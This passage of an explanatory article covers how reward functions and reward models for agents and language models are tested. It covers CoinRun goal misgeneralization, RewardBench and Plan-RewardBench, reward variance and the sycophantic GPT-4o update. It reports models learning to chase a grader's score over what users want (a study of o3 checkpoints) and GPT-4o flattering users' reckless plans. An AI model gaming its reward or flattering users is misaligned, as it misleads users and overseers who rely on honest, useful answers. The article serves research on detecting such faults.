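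How long the agent trains also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on the repaired rewards, first for as long as they had trained agents during the repair and then for longer. Longer training left performance unchanged in the traffic task and improved it in the pandemic task. In the insulin task, performance eventually got worse, which suggests that the agent had found a fault in the reward that agents trained for less time had not. A designer who plans to train for longer should therefore repeat the comparisons using trajectories from the longer-trained agent.

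### A correct reward and the wrong goal

All of these methods look for faults in the reward function, but an agent can also learn the wrong behavior when the reward function is right. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

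The reward function passes any pairwise test of this behaviour, because a run that collects the coin returns 10 and a run that misses it returns 0. The agent had learned to reach the end of the level, which gave the same reward as long as the coin was there. More training on the same levels would not have corrected the mistake, because the coin was always at the end.

In the same study, agents ignored the coin less often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. Quite a small change can be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of the level, and the agent went for the coin wherever it was. So a designer whose reward function has passed the test should also ask which simpler goal would have earned the same reward in training, and include training situations in which that goal earns less.

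Language models raise a harder version of the problem. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to produce what the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compare this with the agent that ran past the coin. The technical paper, Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), points out that a model that seeks reward and a model that does what was intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Comparing their answers on ordinary tasks therefore cannot tell them apart.

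The researchers separated the two by training the model on made-up documents that presented the grader's supposed preferences as fact and stated that the users or developers wanted the opposite. They then measured how often the model followed each side. Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader would not have separated the two. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives the example of a model that learns that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in a program. If the model switches to that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users want the style too.

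They applied this to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and left out safety training. Later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preference more often than earlier ones. This is one run of one model, and beliefs implanted through documents may not work like beliefs that a model forms during training. But the result suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency to seek reward for its own sake. Correcting the grader's rankings prevents some of the harm this tendency does, but also hides the tendency.

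## The same test applied to reward models for language models

Benchmarks for the reward models behind chatbots repeat a pairwise test over thousands of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores an answer to a prompt, and training adjusts the language model to raise that score. Each benchmark prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. The reward model's *accuracy* is the share of prompts for which it scores the better answer higher.

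The answer plays the part of the trajectory, and the prompt is the starting point that both answers must share. Most reward models learn from people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that a person will choose answer A over answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Since only the difference matters, training leaves a reward model free to add any constant to all its scores for a prompt. Comparing answers to different prompts is therefore as invalid as comparing drives on different routes.

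Knox and colleagues treat one clear reversal as proof that the reward function is flawed. Every reward model on the benchmarks below has many reversals, so the useful information is how often and where they occur.

### How the benchmarks build their pairs

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a set of 2,985 prompts with two answers each, covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Some prompts pair a correct program with a buggy one. For others, the better answer depends on whether the model should have refused the request.

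*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. About 70 per cent of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In most domains, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. The labelling method varies by domain.

| Domain | What makes an answer right | Best score listed |
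|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models independently call it accurate | 87.2 |
| Precise instructions | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | It matches the majority answer, and a person has checked it | 89.8 |
| Safety | It complies or refuses as a written rubric requires | 96.9 |
| Focus | It answers the actual prompt, not a slightly altered one | 98.4 |
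| Ties | It is one of several equally good answers | 90.6 |

The ties domain tests how a reward model scores several right answers to the same prompt, which an ordinary pair cannot test. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a reward model should score all seven above any wrong one. The score gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gaps among the right answers. Otherwise, training might teach the language model to answer "green" every time.

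The best reward model in the paper's results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 84.1 over the six domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge, gets 79.5, and Claude Opus 4 gets 76.5. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Part of the drop in scores from the first benchmark comes from the format. If a reward model ranks the right answer above each of three wrong ones 90 per cent of the time, it puts the right answer first between 70 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on how often its errors coincide. But Malik and colleagues found that the old and new scores agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

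### Whole trajectories of agents that use tools

A language model acting as an agent can search, call programs and revise its plan over dozens of steps. Its final answer may be fluent but contradict what the tools returned, so the evaluator has to see the whole run. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Plan-RewardBench to test evaluators on whole runs. None of the six other benchmarks in their comparison tests preferences between complete trajectories. Outside that comparison, they mention AgentRewardBench (2025), which tests whether automatic evaluators can judge full runs by web-browsing agents.

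Plan-RewardBench has 1,171 pairs in four families: refusing unsafe requests, recognising when no tool helps, planning, and recovering from errors. Both trajectories in a pair have the same user request and available tools. About 70 per cent of the trajectories are natural runs by several different models. The rest contain deliberate errors, such as a dropped budget limit or a retry that repeats the failed call unchanged. For some of these, a language model made a small edit to the text of a good run but left the tool records alone, so the result is slightly wrong but looks as polished as the original.

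Language models also supplied the labels. Each trajectory's score was the median of three judgements on a scale from 1 to 5, and a further review settled or discarded the cases where the judgements conflicted. The researchers then paired a high scorer with a lower one and kept the pair only if a separate direct comparison agreed. In most families, the preferred and rejected trajectories have almost the same average length, so an evaluator can't succeed just by preferring the longer one. In the safety family, however, the rejected trajectories are nearly twice as long on average.

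Two people also judged 291 of the pairs, and their agreement with each other was substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This shows that people can answer the questions consistently, but not how often their answers matched the labels.

Some evaluators read both trajectories together and choose one, and they may favour whichever comes first. Wang and colleagues therefore present each pair in both orders and average the results, so an evaluator that always picks the first trajectory scores exactly 50 per cent. The average does not measure consistency. An evaluator that is right in both orders on 40 per cent of pairs and picks the first trajectory on the other 60 per cent scores 70 per cent, the same as one that is right in both orders on 70 per cent of pairs and wrong in both orders on the rest.

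| Evaluator | How it works | Average | Hard multi-turn planning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | General model, compares two runs | 70.0 | 68.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | General model, compares two runs | 68.5 | 45.8 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | General model, compares two runs | 66.8 | 64.7 | 40.7 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model, scores each run alone | 69.2 | 65.0 | 58.5 |
| RRM-32B | Reward model, compares two runs and explains | 66.5 | 62.1 | 60.3 |

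The best general model and the best reward model are too close to separate on this benchmark, because the sampling error of an average over this many pairs is roughly 1.6 points. The differences between families are much larger. On safety, the reward models that score each run alone get between 49 and 59 per cent, close to guessing. GPT-5 leads on safety, but that lead may be unreliable because the family has only 51 pairs and GPT-5.1 was one of the models that supplied the labels.

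Accuracy stays steady for inputs below about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and drops sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators do worse than chance. It falls most for evaluators that compare two trajectories, probably because they have to read both at once. Results beyond 32,000 tokens can come from only a few combined pairs, though, because the longest single trajectory is just under 30,000 tokens.

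The results differ when length is measured in turns instead of tokens. On runs of more than 30 turns, the judges that compare runs are still right 65.8 per cent of the time, while the reward models that score runs separately are right 52.0 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy is also low on very short runs, at 58.5 per cent, perhaps because most of them come from the family in which the right decision is to use no tool. In that family, judges often prefer an agent that makes pointless tool calls to one that simply answers. In the planning family, weak judges prefer a run that carries out the user's original request to one that follows the user's later correction.

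### Whether accuracy predicts the trained model

A reward model's benchmark score is useful to a developer if it predicts how good a language model will be after training on that reward. Several studies have tested this by training the same language model with different reward models.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect approximations of it. Frick and colleagues used each of nine public reward models to train a language model, then collected 12,190 blind human votes comparing the resulting models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used 13 in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. *R-Align* (2026)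 studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict.

In the table, "choosing" means that the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no training at all.

| Study | Use of the reward | Correlation between accuracy and results |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Choosing | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Choosing | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | Training | 0.64 |
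| Frick and colleagues | Training | 0.77 on their own benchmark, negative on RewardBench |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | Training | Above 0.77 on its own benchmark, at most 0.32 on a multilingual RewardBench |
| *R-Align* | Training | 0.22 to 0.38 on three benchmarks |
| Shang and colleagues | Training | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it chooses among a language model's answers better than it predicts the results of training on its scores. Choosing depends only on how the reward model ranks a few ordinary answers, which is almost what the benchmark measures. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy also predicts choosing for agents. They had evaluators pick one of four runs on a separate test of tool use. Random picks score 49.3 on this test and perfect picks score 61.5. Qwen-Plus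 reached 55.1, about half the possible gain, while a judge with near-chance accuracy on Plan-RewardBench gained almost nothing. Training is harder to predict because it changes which answers the model writes, and a reward model with low error on the old answers can still have high error on the new ones.

The fit between the reward model and the language model also matters. Malik and colleagues trained one language model separately with each of 17 reward models. Those with benchmark accuracy scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Reward models built on a different base model from the language model's, or trained on different kinds of prompts, did much worse, even when their benchmark scores were among the highest. The researchers advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

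Correlations can also be weak because the reward models being compared are too similar. On one benchmark in *R-Align*, every accuracy was between 73 and 76 per cent, so the accuracies varied too little to predict much. A score that also checks the judge's reasons correlated at 0.947 with the results on the same benchmark, because a judge can pick the better answer for a bad reason.

The strong correlations need caution too. A correlation of 0.77 among only nine reward models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Several of these papers also introduce the benchmark or score that does best in them. Apart from Frick and colleagues, who used votes, studies in this area often use another reward model in place of human judgement.

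Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench, but training with four of them produced language models that human voters rated slightly below the original model.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a fault that a good RewardBench score can hide. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward mainly by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *Nemotron-Cascade* concludes that such weaknesses matter more to the outcome of training than the RewardBench score does.

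### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically, yet language models trained with them can improve at very different speeds. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this difference to *reward variance*, the spread of scores among the answers the language model currently tends to write.

The usual training algorithms make an answer more likely if it scores above the language model's current average, and less likely if it scores below. In the simplest case, each answer has its own adjustable number, and the probabilities depend on these numbers. The push on an answer's number is then

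push = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

A small example shows the effect. A language model gives three answers equally often, and we compare two reward models.

| Answer | True worth | Accurate reward | Inaccurate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |

The accurate reward ranks all three pairs correctly, while the inaccurate one ranks C above B and gets two of the three right. But the push on answer A is ⅓ × 0.01, or about 0.003, under the accurate reward and ⅓ × 0.63, or about 0.21, under the inaccurate one. After one training step of size 1, the average true worth of the model's answers rises from 0.500 to 0.501 with the accurate reward and to 0.553 with the inaccurate one, a gain almost fifty times as large.

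Multiplying the accurate reward by 50 would solve the problem here, and developers usually put rewards on a common scale. A common scale does not help if answers the language model never writes take up most of the reward model's range. The reward model might give gibberish −100 and every sensible answer about 0.5. This is also why the same reward model can work well for training one language model and badly for another.

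The pairwise test uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot detect too little spread between them, however many pairs it includes. A developer can measure the spread separately, without any training, by sampling answers from the language model and scoring them.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance. They also trained a small language model with five ordinary reward models and a sixth that ranked everything correctly but gave scores that were close together. The sixth improved the language model more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on standard answer pairs. The negative correlation is due in large part to the sixth reward model, which the researchers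 built to be accurate and slow, so it does not mean that accuracy generally hurts. An average of variance and accuracy correlated best with the gain, at 0.94.

The spread of a reward model's scores affects how fast a language model learns, but the language model can learn the wrong thing if those scores are inaccurate. In a second experiment, training on RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model with the most spread, raised the reward model's own scores more than training on any other did, but RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly. In the first experiment, training on some imperfect rewards worked better early on than training on the true reward, but this advantage can disappear in longer training, when the language model starts to exploit the errors in those rewards.

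In the extreme case, every attempt gets the same reward. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, trained agents to fix software, giving a reward of 1 if the repaired program passed its tests and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average across several attempts at the same task. When all of them fail, every reward equals the average, so the agent learns nothing from them, even if one attempt nearly found the bug.

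The agent's own model compared the failed attempts in pairs, and its preferences were turned into small extra rewards of at most 0.15 in either direction. A failed attempt can therefore never score as high as a successful one. In the longer of two training runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved on one standard test rose from 32.1 to 34.7 per cent. Random extra rewards of the same size did not produce these gains.

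### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Accuracy, like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, counts every reversal equally. Averaging over categories can make serious reversals even harder to see. RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, so a reward model whose safety score falls from 95 to 65 loses only 5 points overall. On Plan-RewardBench, Qwen3-30B-A3B averages a respectable 66.8 but scores below chance on safety. A developer who picked it for its average could reward agents for carrying out unsafe requests.

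Shang and colleagues try to separate the reversals that harm training from those that don't. In their analysis, an error is usually harmless if the wrongly scored answer still scores below the language model's current average, because training makes that answer rarer anyway.

Some reward model errors even help training. For example, a prompt might have a best answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1. The mediocre answer starts out much more likely than the best one. Training pushes on each answer in proportion to its probability, so the mediocre answer becomes more likely first and crowds out the best one, and progress stalls. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training avoids this stall and reaches the best answer sooner.

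Shang and colleagues saw the same effect in practice when they trained a small language model to follow two rules at once, with half a point for each rule it obeyed. When one rule was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one. Giving a point only for obeying both could then work better, though not for every pair of rules.

They turned the analysis into a "harm-aware" accuracy, which ignores a reversal if all the worse answers score below the language model's average. It usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to answers that the language model rarely writes did not consistently help.

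"Harm" here means harm to the progress of training, which is different from harm to people. The analysis also treats errors on very unlikely answers as harmless, and its guarantee for them weakens quickly with time. The initial probability of such answers has to be below

2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

where ε is the largest acceptable difference between the resulting policies, Δ the largest error in the reward, B the size of the features that describe an answer, and T the length of training. With ε = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, the limit is about one in 2 million for T = 1 and one in 49 billion for T = 2. Longer training can therefore bring out an error that seemed too rare to matter.

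None of these benchmarks weights a pair by how much damage the worse answer would do. A simple alternative is to use a reward model's accuracy in its worst category instead of its average accuracy. When Frick and colleagues did this, the correlation with the human votes rose slightly, to 0.80. They suggest that a language model can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

Other work looks for reversals deliberately. Plan-RewardBench includes near misses for this purpose, and RewardBench includes pairs that researchers wrote to mislead evaluators. *Reward Auditor* (2025) alters the inputs to a reward model and calculates a risk score from how much its judgement worsens. Reward models with higher risk scores tended to produce language models that performed worse, with a rank correlation of −0.881 between risk and performance. That is stronger than most of the correlations with accuracy,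 but the language models were also given altered inputs, so the result may not hold in ordinary use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how a reward can go wrong in a product even when most of the checks look good. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal from user ratings and changed the use of memory and newer data.

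Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It describes this as an early assessment.

Before the launch, offline tests of maths, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it. Expert testers' concerns were mostly about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. No test in the deployment process measured it either, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI chose to trust the positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

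OpenAI does not say whether it tested the combined reward on pairs of answers, so the parallel with pairwise testing is an inference. A test pair could be two answers to a user who announces a reckless plan, one pointing out the main risk and the other praising the plan. We can invent scores for the two.

| | Primary signal | User ratings | Combined, 80/20 | Combined, 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
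| Points out the risk | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The primary signal ranks this pair correctly under both weightings, but the combined reward reverses the ranking once user ratings make up more than four ninths of the total. Testing the signals one at a time would not reveal the weight at which this happens, so evaluators have to score the pair with the combined reward that the language model trains on.

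The A/B test was also a kind of comparison, since it used ratings and side-by-side preferences. But both those judgements and the new reward signal came from users reacting to answers they had just read, and a reward will tend to pass a test that shares its bias.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter statement, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This resembles cutting off a driving trajectory before the crash. A user may reasonably give a thumbs-up to one encouraging reply, but the damage comes from weeks of encouragement. To show this, a pairwise test would need to compare whole series of conversations, and the people judging them would have to consider the later consequences.

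After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and let behaviour problems block a launch. Those tests examine a model after training, but the pair about the reckless plan could be scored before training, and the company's guidelines already established which of the two should score higher.
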